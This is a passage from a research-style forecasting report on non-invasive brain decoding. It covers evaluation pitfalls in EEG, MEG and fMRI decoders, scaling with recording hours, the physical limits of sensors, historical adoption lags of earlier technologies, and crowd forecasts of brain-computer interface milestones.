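| Zhang and colleagues | Typing, MEG | 9 people, 10 hours | 39% of words wrong | Under 2% with implants |
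| *Removing Timing Shortcuts* | Heard words, MEG | 1 person, 80 hours | 9.5% right out of 50 words | 2% by guessing |
| Horikawa | Viewed videos, fMRI | 6 people, 17 hours | About 50% right out of 100 | 1% by guessing |
| Horikawa | Recalled videos, fMRI | 6 people, 17 hours | Up to nearly 40% right out of 100 | 1% by guessing |

### How scores mislead

Brain2Qwerty v2 uses a language model to turn noisy guesses into sentences. According to The Decoder, this cut the share of wrong words from 55% to 39% but raised the share of wrong characters from 28% to 31%, because the language model sometimes invents sentences. For one volunteer, "cars are not allowed on this road" came out as "had she not fallen down the stairs". A patient would notice the mistake and try again, but someone reading a transcript of another person's thoughts would have no sign of it, because the wrong sentence is as fluent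 as a right one.

A language model writes one word at a time, using the words before it. During testing, several systems reported to turn EEG into text received the correct preceding word at every step, a practice known as teacher forcing. A model given "she poured herself a cup of" has a good chance of getting the next word right without any brain data.

*Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?* (2024) found that teacher forcing, which gives the model the correct preceding words as it predicts each new one, at least tripled the scores. Without it, the output often began "He was..." whatever the person had read. Models given random noise scored about as well as models given EEG, so the scores were no evidence that anything had been decoded. *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?* (2026) notes that DeWave, a well-known system from 2023, used teacher forcing in its evaluation, and that gains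 in later work still depended on it.

EEG may still contain some information about language. *Brain-CLIPLM*, which first recovers keywords and then has a language model build a sentence around them, reports finding sentence-specific information beyond what the language model could guess. That fits the SemKey result from the previous section, though a few keywords are much less than a transcript.

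**Test items can resemble the training items.** *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (2024) examined methods that produce realistic pictures from fMRI. Most had been tested on the data set of photographs described above, where the training and test pictures show similar kinds of scene. The paper tested them on a second data set, in which the test photographs came from categories absent from training and some test images were artificial. The methods generalised poorly. A decoder can apparently produce a convincing picture by recognising a familiar category, such as "surfer", and letting the image generator fill in the details.

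This criticism applies less to the 93.2% retrieval score, because the decoder had to tell one zebra picture from another. The score still doesn't show that the decoder would work on kinds of pictures it wasn't trained on.

Text experiments can have the same fault. *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?* used recordings in which people read and imagined one set of texts four times and another set 16 times. If researchers split such data at random into training and test sets, nearly every test text would also appear in training, and the decoder would only have to recognise it. Lévy and colleagues took more care, grouping similar sentences and keeping each group entirely in the training set or the test set.

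**Muscles and movement.** The eyes move across a line of text in a pattern that depends on the words, and EEG electrodes pick up those movements. A decoder could learn from them and appear to read the brain. To limit this, Lévy and colleagues kept the letters off the screen and had volunteers look at a small square that turned with each keystroke. Tiny movements of the tongue or jaw could mislead a decoder in the same way in experiments on silent speech. The finger-control signals that Brain2Qwerty uses do come from the brain, so they are not this kind of error, but they are a poor guide to how well the system would work on someone who is only thinking.

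### Checking a new claim

*A Survey on Bridging EEG Signals and Generative AI* (2025) passes on three recommendations for EEG-to-text research: researchers should test the model on random noise, avoid giving it the correct words, and report confidence intervals and effect sizes. The other faults require a few more checks.

1. Find out whether the person was typing, listening, imagining or recalling something on cue.
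2. Work out what guessing would score under the same rule, and what the language model would score without any brain data.
3. Check that the system built each sentence from its own earlier output.
4. Look for a test in which the researchers replaced the brain data with noise or with recordings from other trials. The score should collapse.
5. Look for a similar test using only the timing of events, or only eye and muscle signals.
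6. Compare the test items with the training items. Repeated sentences and familiar categories make the task easier.
7. Check how many people took part, how long each was recorded, how many repetitions were averaged, and how the worst participant did.

The second check needs care because some comparisons are too easy to beat. In the patient-request experiment, the system got 65.6% of words wrong with one recording per word, while the language model alone got 73.8% wrong. The brain data therefore reduced the error rate by about 8 percentage points. The system got 97.1% of words wrong when it received noise, but using that as the baseline would overstate the improvement as 31.5 points, because noise made the language model perform worse than it did alone.

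A result that fails one check can still have some value. The word decoder with the timing problem failed the fourth check completely, but a simpler version trained on the same recordings beat chance.

### Where the results fall on the ladder

**Level 1 (reaction)** is the closest to being met, but none of these experiments tests it directly. EEG results on other tasks suggest that 80% accuracy on single events is hard to reach. Lévy and colleagues found that a simple classifier could tell left-hand from right-hand keystrokes 64% of the time with EEG, where guessing would give 50%. They also cite a public benchmark in which accuracy at distinguishing four imagined movements was 43.3%, where guessing would give 25%. The brain's response to an error may be easier to detect than keystrokes or imagined movements, so some people could already meet Level 1. A test with a wearable device and ten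 minutes of calibration would show whether they do.

**Level 2 (perception)** requires a decoder to pick the right word out of 50 half the time after ten minutes of calibration. The clean MEG result is 9.5% after about 80 hours of recording, with the decoder given the start of each word. The excellent results on photographs don't count towards this level, and they used even longer scanning sessions than most language experiments.

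**Level 3 (silent speech)** has not been reached. Brain2Qwerty v2 got 22% of words wrong for its best volunteer, under the 25% limit, but that volunteer was typing, and the average across all nine volunteers was 39%. Calibration took ten hours instead of two. The fMRI decoder worked on imagined stories, but its loose paraphrases would fail a test based on exact words.

**Level 4 (unworded thought)** has a partial result from the recalled videos, where the decoder picked the right video out of 100 nearly 40% of the time. This doesn't show that a decoder could tell which of two options a person has chosen, because two random videos differ in almost everything, while "let the boat pass" and "stop the boat" involve the same river and the same boat. Horikawa decoded what people were picturing, and a decision about the picture may be harder to recover.

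None of these systems provides evidence of decoding at **Level 5 (hidden belief)**. All of them relied on cooperative volunteers, and the fMRI language decoder performed worse when its volunteers stopped cooperating.

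## Projecting from more data and better sensors

Decoders could improve if researchers record volunteers for longer, which gives the software more examples to learn from, or if engineers build sensors that pick up a clearer signal. A forecaster can extend both trends, but the gains from longer recordings may level off, and physical limits constrain how much sensors can improve.

### How accuracy grows with hours of recording

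In most studies, each doubling of the training data adds about the same amount to the score. As a formula,

score = a + b × log₂(hours),

where b is the gain per doubling. Researchers call this log-linear growth. It makes progress predictable but increasingly expensive, because going from 100 to 200 hours helps only as much as going from 10 to 20.

The broadest test is *Scaling laws for decoding images from brain activity*, by Banville and colleagues. They combined eight public datasets of EEG, MEG, 3-tesla fMRI, and 7-tesla fMRI, recorded while 84 people looked at pictures for a total of 498 hours. A decoder predicted each picture's embedding from brain activity during a single viewing, and was scored by the correlation between the predicted and true embeddings (0 is useless, 1 is perfect). Scores rose log-linearly with the amount of data, without reaching a plateau.

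The gains were small, though. The fitted slopes were 0.045 for EEG, 0.048 for 3-tesla fMRI, 0.064 for MEG and 0.075 for 7-tesla fMRI. If these are gains per tenfold increase in hours, the reading that best fits the paper's cost projections, doubling the hours adds only about 0.014 to the correlation for EEG and 0.023 for 7-tesla fMRI. Banville and colleagues estimate that $131,200 of recordings would give a correlation of 0.21 with MEG or 0.36 with 7-tesla fMRI. At their hourly prices of $550 and $1,093, that would buy about 240 hours of MEG or 120 hours of fMRI.

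*Scaling Law in Neural Data* (Sato, Tomeoka and colleagues, 2024) reports a much steeper curve, based on 175 hours of EEG recorded over 48 days from one man reading aloud. The decoder was given five seconds of EEG and had to pick the matching speech from 512 five-second clips. It picked correctly 48.5% of the time when trained on all the data and 2.5% of the time when trained on about 10 hours, compared with 0.2% for guessing. Accuracy rose by an average of 11 percentage points with each doubling of the data and was still rising at 175 hours.

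This experiment's curve could be a poor guide to reading thoughts because the man was speaking, so his face muscles contaminated the EEG. When the decoder received only signals from around his eyes or lips, it still put the right clip in its top ten up to 29% of the time, compared with 2% by guessing. Sato and colleagues then trained versions of the decoder to ignore those signals. Accuracy on muscle and eye signals fell to between 3% and 7%, while accuracy on EEG fell only from 76% to about 70%. This suggests that eye and lip movements explain little of the result, but the team did not record the tongue or jaw muscles separately.

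The other complication is vocabulary. Longer recordings contain more distinct words, and accuracy rose with the share of test words that had also appeared in training. Some of the gain from extra hours may therefore come from covering more of the test words. This source of improvement will run out as the share, which was 85% with the full dataset, approaches 100%.

*Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG*, a newer experiment without speech, recorded one volunteer with 19 dry electrodes for 49 hours as they read Sherlock Holmes stories one word at a time. Accuracy again rose in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of data, without levelling off. But the decoder was weak, typically placing the right word among its ten best guesses about 7 percentage points more often than with shuffled brain data. Removing four electrodes near the visual areas cut the word-level gain by about a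 third, so some of the signal probably came from seeing the word rather than understanding it. The researchers also trained only one decoder at each data size, so the curve's exact shape is uncertain.

*Towards decoding individual words* also reports roughly log-linear growth, but its decoder is the one that could exploit the timing between words. Larger training sets may have taught it to use that timing better, so the curve may overstate how quickly brain reading improves.

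### More people or more hours each

Banville and colleagues found that recording more hours from the same person helped steadily, while adding people helped little. In their largest EEG group, going from 24 to 48 people raised the correlation by 0.004, which was not statistically significant. *Towards decoding individual words* also recommends recording a few people over many sessions. *MEG-XL* (2026) notes that reasonable accuracy with that method still takes tens of hours from each person.

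Mauricio, Lopes and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Scaling Laws for EEG Decoding*, recommending that recording more people take priority over recording each person for longer. They trained five kinds of decoder on four EEG datasets. With enough people in the training set, about two minutes of imagined movement per person, or four minutes for detecting an abnormal EEG, gave most of the available improvement.

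The disagreement comes largely from how the studies tested their decoders. Banville and colleagues tested on the same people whose recordings they had used for training, so more data from each person helped. Mauricio and colleagues tested on people who were not in the training data, and used coarse tasks such as detecting whether someone's EEG is abnormal. The answer depends mostly on the person, so a second hour of recording from the same person adds little. Even in their study, splitting a fixed amount of data differently between more people and more hours per person usually made little difference.

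Brain2Qwerty v2 falls in between, because pooling the typists' recordings helped a lot but each typist had still contributed many hours.

The milestones depend mainly on how decoders perform on new people, because even Level 3 allows only two hours of calibration. The most relevant trend to project would be how well a decoder trained on many people works on someone new after a short session. Long recordings of one person provide little evidence about this. *LibriBrain* (2025), which introduced a dataset of over 50 hours of MEG from a single volunteer, notes that current decoders rarely work even on a different dataset. *MEG-XL* tries to reduce the hours needed from each new user by first training on other recordings. Results of that kind will be more useful for forecasting Levels 1 to 3 than even longer recordings of one person.

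### A worked extrapolation

Brain2Qwerty v2 has the most useful published curve of error against training data because it measures errors in whole typed sentences. *Text Without Typing* reports that the part of the system that reads letters from the MEG signal got roughly 50% of characters wrong with 20 hours of training data and roughly 25% wrong with 90 hours. The hours are pooled across all the volunteers.

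A sensible target is a character error rate of 10%. The same component now gets 28% of characters and 55% of words wrong, according to The Decoder. If errors keep clustering within words to the same degree, a 10% character error rate would mean about a quarter of words wrong, which is the Level 3 limit.

Going from 20 to 90 hours is 2.17 doublings, so each doubling removed about 11.5 percentage points of error. Zhang and colleagues describe the improvement as log-linear. If that trend continues, removing the next 15 points would take another 1.3 doublings, or about 220 hours in total. At $550 an hour, all 220 hours would cost about $120,000.

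But a straight line cannot be right for long, because it reaches zero errors at 405 hours and negative errors after that. A more realistic curve is a power law, in which each doubling removes a fixed share of the remaining errors. It may also have a floor, a level of error that no amount of data can remove:

error = floor + A × hours^(−k).

All the curves in this table pass through the same two published points.

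| Assumed curve | Total hours to reach 10% | Cost at $550 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line, 11.5 points per doubling | 220 | $120,000 |
| Power law with no floor | 660 | $360,000 |
| Power law with a floor of 5% | 1,200 | $650,000 |
| Power law with a floor of 8% | 3,200 | $1.7 million |
| Any curve with a floor of 10% or more | Never | – |

Small inaccuracies in the starting figures also matter. If the error at 90 hours was 28%, the figure in *The Decoder*, the straight line gives about 310 hours and the power law with no floor gives 1,300.

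We can't tell from the existing data which row is right. Mauricio and colleagues fitted a curve with an error floor to each of their 20 combinations of decoder and dataset. Eleven fits put the floor at zero and nine put it higher. On the recordings of imagined movement, four decoders had a floor of zero and the fifth levelled off at a high error, so the apparent limit can depend on the software as much as on the brain data. When extended from half of the available people to all of them, the curves usually predicted the results with small errors, but that is only one doubling, and going from 90 hours to 3,200 would take about five.

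Money and scanner time are unlikely to be the main obstacles. One scanner running 20 hours a week would collect 220 hours in 11 weeks and 3,200 hours in about three years, and using several scanners would shorten this. The longest MEG recording of one person's language responses grew from about 10 hours in 2022 to about 80 in 2026, doubling every 16 months. So for typed sentences, MEG could plausibly approach the Level 3 error rate before 2030, unless the error floor is high.

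That forecast is about typing, but Level 3 requires silent speech. *Decoding silent reading* describes an experiment by Csaky and colleagues (2025) with a five-word vocabulary. Their decoders correctly identified 30% to 40% of the words that volunteers read silently, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. Accuracy was essentially at chance when volunteers imagined the words, so forecasters don't yet have an upward trend to extrapolate.

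A result at chance doesn't prove that the signal is missing, since Sato and colleagues' decoder also looked poor until they had recorded for far longer than usual. But hundreds of hours of imagined speech are hard to collect, because trials are slow and repetitive, and bored volunteers stop following the instructions. *Decoding silent reading* therefore proposes to train on reading and listening, in the hope that the decoder will pick up word meanings that are also present in inner speech. The fMRI decoder that recovered the gist of imagined stories after training on heard ones gives this plan some support. If it works with MEG or EEG, the hours of reading and listening data will count towards Level 3. Until then, a date for Level 3 based on the typing curve would be mostly guesswork.

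### What better sensors could change

A clearer signal can replace a lot of data. Banville and colleagues needed 57 viewings with 7-tesla fMRI, about 2,300 with MEG and about 5,000 with EEG to decode pictures barely above chance. Jude and colleagues' typing implant also needed very little calibration, so a much better external sensor could make calibrating on new people easier. How much better external sensors can get depends on what each method measures.

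**Electric fields.** The skull conducts electricity much less well than the brain or scalp, so currents spread sideways on their way out. Two active patches of cortex a centimetre apart can produce almost the same pattern on the scalp. Extra electrodes sample that blurred pattern more finely but recover only a little of the lost detail. Quieter electronics would not help much, because much of the interference comes from muscles and the rest of the brain.

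Better software could still help. Banville and colleagues found that deep learning roughly doubled EEG scores compared with a simple linear decoder, but improved fMRI scores by only 10% to 20%. Even software that separates some of the signal from the noise can't recover detail that never reached the electrodes.

Magnetic fields aren't blurred this way, but they weaken quickly with distance. Conventional MEG sensors must be cooled with liquid helium, and the insulation keeps them two or three centimetres from the scalp. Brain2Qwerty v2 needs a room-sized scanner (The Next Web, *Meta's AI reads typed sentences from the brain, no surgery required*, 2026).

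Optically pumped magnetometers (OPMs) work without liquid helium. Each one shines a laser through a small cell of warm vapour, and the amount of light that gets through changes with the magnetic field. OPMs can sit in a wearable helmet about six millimetres from the scalp. The cortex is roughly 1.5 centimetres further in, so OPMs are about half as far from the source as helium-cooled sensors are. The field falls off with roughly the square of distance, so the signal should be three or four times as strong. However, typical OPMs are a few times noisier than helium-cooled sensors, which cancels much of the gain.

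OPMs will probably improve comfort and cost more than accuracy. Csaky and colleagues tried them on silent reading and got results in the same modest range as with EEG and conventional MEG. Adding more sensors also looks unpromising, because Brain2Qwerty v2 performed nearly as well with half of its sensors, according to *The Decoder*. OPMs still need magnetic shielding because the Earth's field is hundreds of millions of times as strong as the brain's, so they can't yet record cleanly in an ordinary office.

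Stronger magnets give fMRI, which measures changes in blood oxygen, a stronger signal and allow smaller voxels. With similar amounts of data and a simple decoder, Banville and colleagues got a correlation of 0.24 at 7 tesla and between 0.08 and 0.13 at 3 tesla. Most hospital scanners use 3 tesla or less. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley have built a 7-tesla scanner that can take functional images with voxels about 0.4 millimetres wide. A French 11.7-tesla scanner produced its first images of living human brains in 2024, with detail down to 0.2 millimetres, but they showed anatomy, not activity.

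A stronger magnet cannot speed up the blood response that fMRI measures. The response to a single word lasts more than ten seconds, and faster imaging only takes more pictures of the same slow change. This is a serious obstacle to transcribing silent speech word by word. It matters much less for a yes-or-no question, because the person can keep the answer in mind for ten seconds or consider the same question several times. Better fMRI could therefore help more with Levels 4 and 5 than with Level 3.

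Tissue scatters near-infrared light so strongly that the light soon loses its original direction. Detectors further from the light source receive light that has travelled deeper, but far less of it. A study listed by Yang and colleagues found that decoding from single trials improves when fNIRS headsets pack their light sources and detectors more densely. Denser headsets would therefore improve on today's, but mostly by giving a sharper picture of the outer cortex.

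**Ultrasound.** Functional ultrasound gets its 0.1-millimetre resolution from high frequencies. At 15 megahertz, sound in soft tissue has a wavelength of about 0.1 millimetres. Bone absorbs high frequencies most, so imaging through an adult skull usually requires lowering the frequency to one or two megahertz. The wavelength is then about 0.8 to 1.5 millimetres, and the resolution is close to that of good fMRI. Sound also travels much faster in bone than in soft tissue, and the skull varies in thickness, so different parts of the beam arrive out of step and blur the image. A computer can correct some of this blur with a detailed scan of the person's skull.

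Ordinary ultrasound has to cross the skull twice, going in and coming out. The photoacoustic method that Wang and colleagues used through intact skulls sends in light instead, so the sound crosses only once, which is one reason to take the method seriously. Either method could eventually give something like fMRI in a smaller and cheaper machine, which would matter a lot for deployment, but neither would remove the delay in the blood response.

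These limits leave no obvious route to a non-invasive sensor as fast as MEG and as spatially detailed as 7-tesla fMRI. Combining recordings from the two would help with content that people can repeat, such as a sentence, but not with a thought that occurs only once, because researchers would have to record it separately in each machine.

### Why the neuron-recording trend says little

Brain technology has a well-known exponential trend. Stevenson and Kording (2011), in *How advances in neural recording affect data analysis*, collected studies from five decades and counted how many individual neurons each had recorded at once. The number doubled about every 7.4 years. Later tallies for electrodes give a doubling time of roughly five to six years, and microscopes have improved much faster. By 2021, a team at Rockefeller University could image about a million neurons in a mouse, roughly twice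 a second.

This trend depends on getting inside the skull, so it is a poor basis for forecasting brain reading in general. Electrode counts grew because engineers learned to fit more contacts onto thin probes, which surgeons or animal researchers then inserted into the brain. The microscopes need a window in the skull and neurons genetically altered to glow when active. Neither advance helps non-invasive sensors get around the skull's poor conduction of electricity or the slow response of blood to brain activity.

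Adding sensors also provides less new information outside the head. Each new contact on a probe can pick up neurons that no other contact reaches, but an EEG electrode or MEG sensor records the combined activity of huge numbers of neurons, and its neighbour records mostly the same ones. The number of sensors has therefore hardly grown. MEG systems with 306 sensors went on sale in the late 1990s, and *LibriBrain* describes its own 306-channel scanner as matching the densest arrays available. Over the same period, Stevenson and Kording's trend implies a roughly twelvefold increase in recorded neurons.

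The trend can also make forecasts too pessimistic. Going from recording a few hundred neurons to all 86 billion in a human brain would take about 28 doublings, or some 200 years at the 2011 rate. That may matter for plans to simulate whole brains from recordings, which *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) assesses. But reading mental content requires far less than recording every neuron. Speech implants work with a few hundred electrodes, and fMRI can identify which photograph a person is viewing without isolating individual neurons.

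A more useful trend for this forecast would be how accuracy on one fixed task changes with each new generation of external sensors, using the same hours of training and testing on people the decoder has never seen. Nobody has published enough of these comparisons to fit a doubling time. For now, a forecaster can expect more data to improve results on perception and typing fairly steadily. A major advance in external sensors is also possible, but a forecaster can't predict when it would happen.

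## Using the histories of earlier technologies

Trends in data and sensors may suggest when a decoder will first work, but not how long it will then take to come into use. Forecasters can estimate that deployment lag by looking at how long earlier technologies took.

### How reference-class forecasting works

Reference-class forecasting sets aside the details of a project and starts from what happened to similar ones. In an interview quoted in Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman traced the idea to a school textbook on decision-making that he and some colleagues were writing about fifty years earlier. He asked everyone to write down how long it would take to finish, and all the answers fell between one and a half and two and a half years. He then asked the group's curriculum expert how other teams had fared from the same stage. The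 expert had given an optimistic estimate like everyone else, despite knowing that about 40% of those teams had never finished and being unable to think of any that had done so in less than seven or eight years.

Most of the evidence for reference class forecasting comes from construction. *Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 61 papers, and most of the comparisons it describes favour the method over conventional estimates. One comparison used 420 completed building projects in Turkey. A study of Icelandic transport projects found no clear reason to switch, perhaps because the existing estimates were fairly accurate. Critics object that the method corrects a forecast without explaining why projects run late.

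Someone forecasting brain reading has perhaps a dozen loosely related technologies to compare it with, while a builder can draw on hundreds of similar buildings. The forecast therefore depends heavily on which technologies they pick. Kahneman advised trying more than one reference class and thinking harder if they give different answers.

### Cvitkovic's twelve histories

Milan Cvitkovic's 2022 essay *Cause Area* summarises how twelve technologies developed, six of which are in the table. Deep brain stimulators treat movement disorders and cochlear implants treat deafness, both by delivering current through implanted electrodes. Transcranial magnetic stimulation applies magnetic pulses from outside the head.

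| Technology | Start | End point | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep brain stimulators | First implants, late 1960s | Consistent use in patients | About 40 |
| Cochlear implants | First implant, 1957 | Hundreds of thousands implanted by 2009 | About 50 |
| Electrode arrays in the cortex | First human user, 2004 | No approved commercial product by 2022 | Over 18 |
| Transcranial magnetic stimulation | First human use, 1985 | US approval for depression, 2008 | 23 |
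| Prozac | Synthesis, 1972 | US approval, 1987 | 15 |
| Mobile phones | Prototype, 1973 | 63% of US households, 2004 | About 30 |

Among the other six, LASIK eye surgery was the fastest, becoming a standard procedure about 8 years after the first operations. LSD took about 15 years from its first known effects on a person to popular use, personal computers about 20 from a working prototype, and breast implants about 30. Devices that pass a weak current through the scalp reached hobbyists in 2012, 14 years after two papers revived interest in them, but still had no US approval ten years later. The Stentrode, an electrode array that doctors thread into a blood vessel in the brain, was still in early trials. The essay dates the first human implant of the Stentrode to 2022, but surgeons had implanted one in 2019.

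Cvitkovic started from a commonly quoted figure of 20 years between demonstration and adoption, judged it too short, and settled on a mean of 30 years from the first human demonstration. Any one technology could differ from that by 20 years in either direction. Cvitkovic adds that no neurotechnology had been widely adopted in under ten years.

The 30 years is a judgement rather than a calculated average. Without the three brain devices that still lacked approval in 2022, the essay's figures give a mean of 26 years and a median of 23. Those three devices would probably raise the mean if they were ever widely adopted.

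The essay separately estimates 10 to 20 years for uses in AI safety, assuming a concerted effort on neurotechnologies then in laboratory or clinical development. Cvitkovic gives two reasons. Neurotechnologies tend to take that long to get from preclinical work to a successful demonstration in people, and safety uses may not need many users. For example, if developers trained an AI system to imitate one person's values, better recordings of that person's moral judgements might make a large difference. The essay's main candidate technology is ultrasound imaging.

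The 10-to-20-year estimate ends at the first successful human demonstration, where the 30-year forecast begins, so it is not a faster version of that forecast. EEG, MEG and fMRI all reached that point decades ago, so the shorter estimate applies mainly to new sensors. The histories also fit it only loosely, since LASIK took about 4 years from conception to human use and cortical arrays took about 25. These technologies were developed with ordinary effort, so we can't use their histories to estimate how much time a concerted effort would save.

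Covid vaccines show that the time saved can be large. *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application* (Hanney, Wooding and colleagues, 2020) lists four ways to shorten medical research: spending more, running stages in parallel, accepting more risk, and speeding up procedures such as ethics review. Vaccine developers used all four. Regulators authorised the first vaccines within a year of the virus's genetic sequence being published, whereas vaccines reportedly take over ten years on average. But several teams already had methods they could adapt from work on related coronaviruses. Brain-reading researchers could also run stages in parallel, by collecting training data while engineers build better sensors. But for Level 3, they haven't yet shown that any sensor outside the head picks up enough of silent speech to transcribe it, and extra spending can't guarantee that they will.

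### Problems with the 30-year figure

Medical researchers often quote an average of 17 years for research to reach patients. Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, found 23 papers that measured such delays and concluded that few were comparable. Some measured from a drug's synthesis and others from ethical approval, and some stopped at publication or at a new guideline. Only one measured the delay up to use in practice. That paper got 17 years by adding results from separate studies, and allowing for the range in just one of them gives a total of between 17 and 23 years.

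*Cause Area* has the same problem, and acknowledges that it does not define adoption consistently. Mobile phones took 10 years to reach shops, 21 to reach 10% of US households and 31 to reach 63%. Cochlear implants took 27 years to reach US approval for adults, the end point used for Prozac, and about 50 to reach hundreds of thousands of users. Start dates are uncertain too. Neurotech Network's *Brain Interfaces* traces deep brain stimulation to an experiment in 1952, which would add about 15 years to the technology's history.

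Kahneman's curriculum expert also counted the teams that gave up. The essay includes some unfinished technologies, but most of its twelve technologies are famous successes, which makes adoption look more certain than it is.

The bigger problem for this forecast is that none of the twelve technologies is a brain scanner. Eight are implants, operations or drugs, which have to be safe inside the body. A better reference class would contain devices that measure the brain from outside and new methods that run on existing devices.

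### A class of external devices and methods

Computed tomography (CT), which builds a picture of the body's interior from X-rays, spread quickly. Doctors first used it to scan a live patient's brain on 1 October 1971. Fourteen months later, hospitals placed orders at a Chicago trade show, each with a $100,000 deposit (Schulz, Stein and Pelc, 2021, *How CT happened*). By May 1980 the United States had 1,471 working scanners, and more than 80% of hospitals with over 500 beds had one. The US Office of Technology Assessment gives these figures in *Summary and Conclusions*, a chapter of a 1981 report, and credits the government's almost open-ended willingness to pay for scans with helping CT spread.

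fMRI took off at a similar speed. Two American laboratories independently detected the blood-oxygen signal in people within a few months of each other in 1991 (*Functional MRI in Radiology*), and *Thirst and Drinking Paradigms* describes an enormous expansion at the start of the 21st century, mainly in basic research. So wide use in research took about ten years. Surgeons now also use fMRI to plan operations.

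Wearable MEG, which uses the OPM sensors described in the previous section, is more recent. University of Nottingham's *OPM-MEG* dates the team's first brain measurements with a single sensor to 2017 and a wearable 13-sensor prototype to 2018. The team launched Cerca Magnetics in 2020, and a Toronto hospital ordered the company's first complete system for delivery in 2021. By 2026 Cerca had sold 19 systems in 12 countries and was still seeking clinical approval in Britain and the United States, according to Magnetics Magazine's *Commercial Traction Builds for Cerca Magnetics Brain Scanner*. Other groups are building their own systems, including one with 144 sensors at Stanford University (2026).

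Methods for reading mental content have progressed much more slowly, even when they needed no new hardware. In 2006 Owen and colleagues asked a woman diagnosed as being in a vegetative state to imagine playing tennis and then walking through her home. Her fMRI responses resembled those of healthy volunteers, which suggested that she was aware and following instructions (*Recovery of consciousness after acute brain injury*). *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, the first systematic test on a large number of patients, came out 18 years later. It covered 353 people at six centres and found hidden responses in 25% of those who showed no visible response to commands. Doctors still use the method mostly in specialist centres.

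Farwell and Donchin built the first P300 speller in 1988, according to *History & Timeline*. The trial in which people with ALS used one at home was published in 2018, and such devices remain rare.

The calculation below leaves out consumer EEG because people can widely adopt a device that doesn't read thoughts. Hans Berger recorded the first human EEG in 1924, and headsets for the public went on sale in the late 2000s, about 85 years later. *Summary of over Fifty Years with Brain-Computer Interfaces* dates the leading maker, Emotiv, to 2011, but an earlier company of that name was already selling headsets in 2009. Neither date helps much in forecasting when devices will read mental content. The headbands covered by *Smart Wearable EEG Devices* (2026) typically have one to four channels and monitor things like sleep, attention and stress.

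For the remaining five cases, the end point is wide use among the people the technology was meant for.

| Technology or method | First human demonstration | Years to wide use |
|---|---|---|
| CT | 1971 | 9 |
| fMRI | 1991 | About 10 |
| Wearable MEG | 2017 | Not reached after 9 |
| Detecting hidden awareness | 2006 | Not reached after 20 |
| P300 speller | 1988 | Not reached after 38 |

Survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, can include the three technologies that have not yet reached wide use. Averaging only the two successes gives about 10 years, a third of Cvitkovic's figure, but leaves those three out. When CT succeeded, it was one of five technologies that had gone that long without wide use, so the estimated chance of a technology not yet being widely used falls to 4/5. Wearable MEG then drops out because its history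 stops at nine years. When fMRI succeeded, it was one of three, so the chance falls to 4/5 × 2/3, or 53%. That leaves a 47% chance of wide use within ten years and no basis for estimating when the rest will reach it.

Five hand-picked cases can't support a precise probability, but they suggest that the lag has two very different typical lengths, which a mean of 30 years doesn't show. CT and fMRI produced images that specialists could use straight away. The two slowest cases both involve inferring what someone is thinking or attending to, as does brain-based oversight.

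### The lag for small-scale use

Overseers might need to scan only a few hundred people with a few dozen machines, in which case they wouldn't have to wait for a mass market. Mobile phones took 21 years to get from their first sale to 63% of American households, but a laboratory that wanted ten phones could have bought them in the first year.

Most of the delay for medical approval also disappears. US regulators held up deep brain stimulators for about 20 years while waiting for trial data, but Cerca sold its scanners to neuroscience centres before getting clinical approval. Researchers still need ethical approval for each study, and anyone who wanted to scan officials would need their consent or a legal power to compel them.

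Building and installing equipment still takes time, though not decades. The Nottingham team took about four years to go from a single sensor to a complete system on sale. A decoder that runs on scanners already in use could skip nearly all of this work.

Having fewer users does not shorten the time needed to establish reliability, and a mistake could matter more when the person scanned runs an AI company. CT was shown to be reliable quickly because doctors could check its pictures. The first patient's scan showed a suspected tumour, and a surgeon removed it and confirmed what it was. This also won over sceptics. One estimate had put the world market at 12 machines, because leading radiologists were discouraging in 1970 and the early scans were slow.

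A decoded thought is much harder to check, as the hidden-awareness research shows. *Pandora's Box* reports that, 18 years after the method was first demonstrated, the six-centre study detected brain responses in only 38% of the patients who were known to be aware from their visible responses to commands. This was partly because the scan was a harder test than the bedside examination, as patients had to understand an instruction and keep following it for some time.

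For small-scale use, the lag could be about 2 years if a decoder runs on existing machines and is as easy to check as CT was, or about 20 years if testing goes as slowly as it did for hidden awareness. Since the two figures differ by a factor of ten, their geometric mean, √(2 × 20) or about 6 years, is a better midpoint than the ordinary average of 11. This is a rough estimate, and AI could shorten the lag by speeding up engineering and analysis, though it would do less to speed up trials that take up volunteers' time.

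Level 1 probably belongs near the short end, because its results are easy to check and suitable EEG headsets are already on sale. Level 5 belongs near the long end, because its testers have to find people who are really hiding something, know what it is, and measure how often the system wrongly flags people who aren't.

Each of these lags starts when someone demonstrates the level in question. For example, if a team reached Level 3 in 2032, the working estimate would put small-scale use in about 2038, with a range from 2034 to 2052, and Cvitkovic's figure would put widespread adoption in about 2062.

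## Weighing crowd forecasts, expert opinion and company roadmaps

To use these lags, a forecaster still needs a date for the first demonstration. Nobody has published one that uses the Level 3 criteria, but crowds, experts and companies have forecast related events such as telepathy, cheap headsets and approved implants. Their dates range from 2026 to 2066. Much of that spread comes from forecasting different events, and some of it reflects what the forecasters stand to gain.

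### What forecasting crowds expect

Metaculus is a website whose members forecast future events and are scored for accuracy. The table includes three of its questions. The broadest is *Will humans be able to communicate via telepathy before 2050?* (exmateriae, 2024). *When will Brain-Computer Interfaces (BCI) reach smartphone-level market penetration?* (Metaculus, 2024) covers mass use, and the third is about when US regulators will let Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, sell to general consumers. The table also includes Manifold's market on cheap, portable headsets and the RAND Forecasting Initiative's question on approval of an implant for able-bodied people.

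| Event | Forecast | Forecasters | Date of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telepathy before 2050 | 60% | 32 | Late 2025 |
| Brain-computer interfaces as common as smartphones | Median April 2066 (middle half 2046 to 2094) | 5 | 2025 |
| Neuralink sales to general consumers | Median June 2034 (middle half August 2029 to January 2043) | 86 | Late 2025 |
| Cheap, portable, non-invasive interface in shops by 2030 | 15% | 28 | 2025 |
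| US approval of an implant for able-bodied people by the end of 2030 | 6% | Not published | February 2025 |

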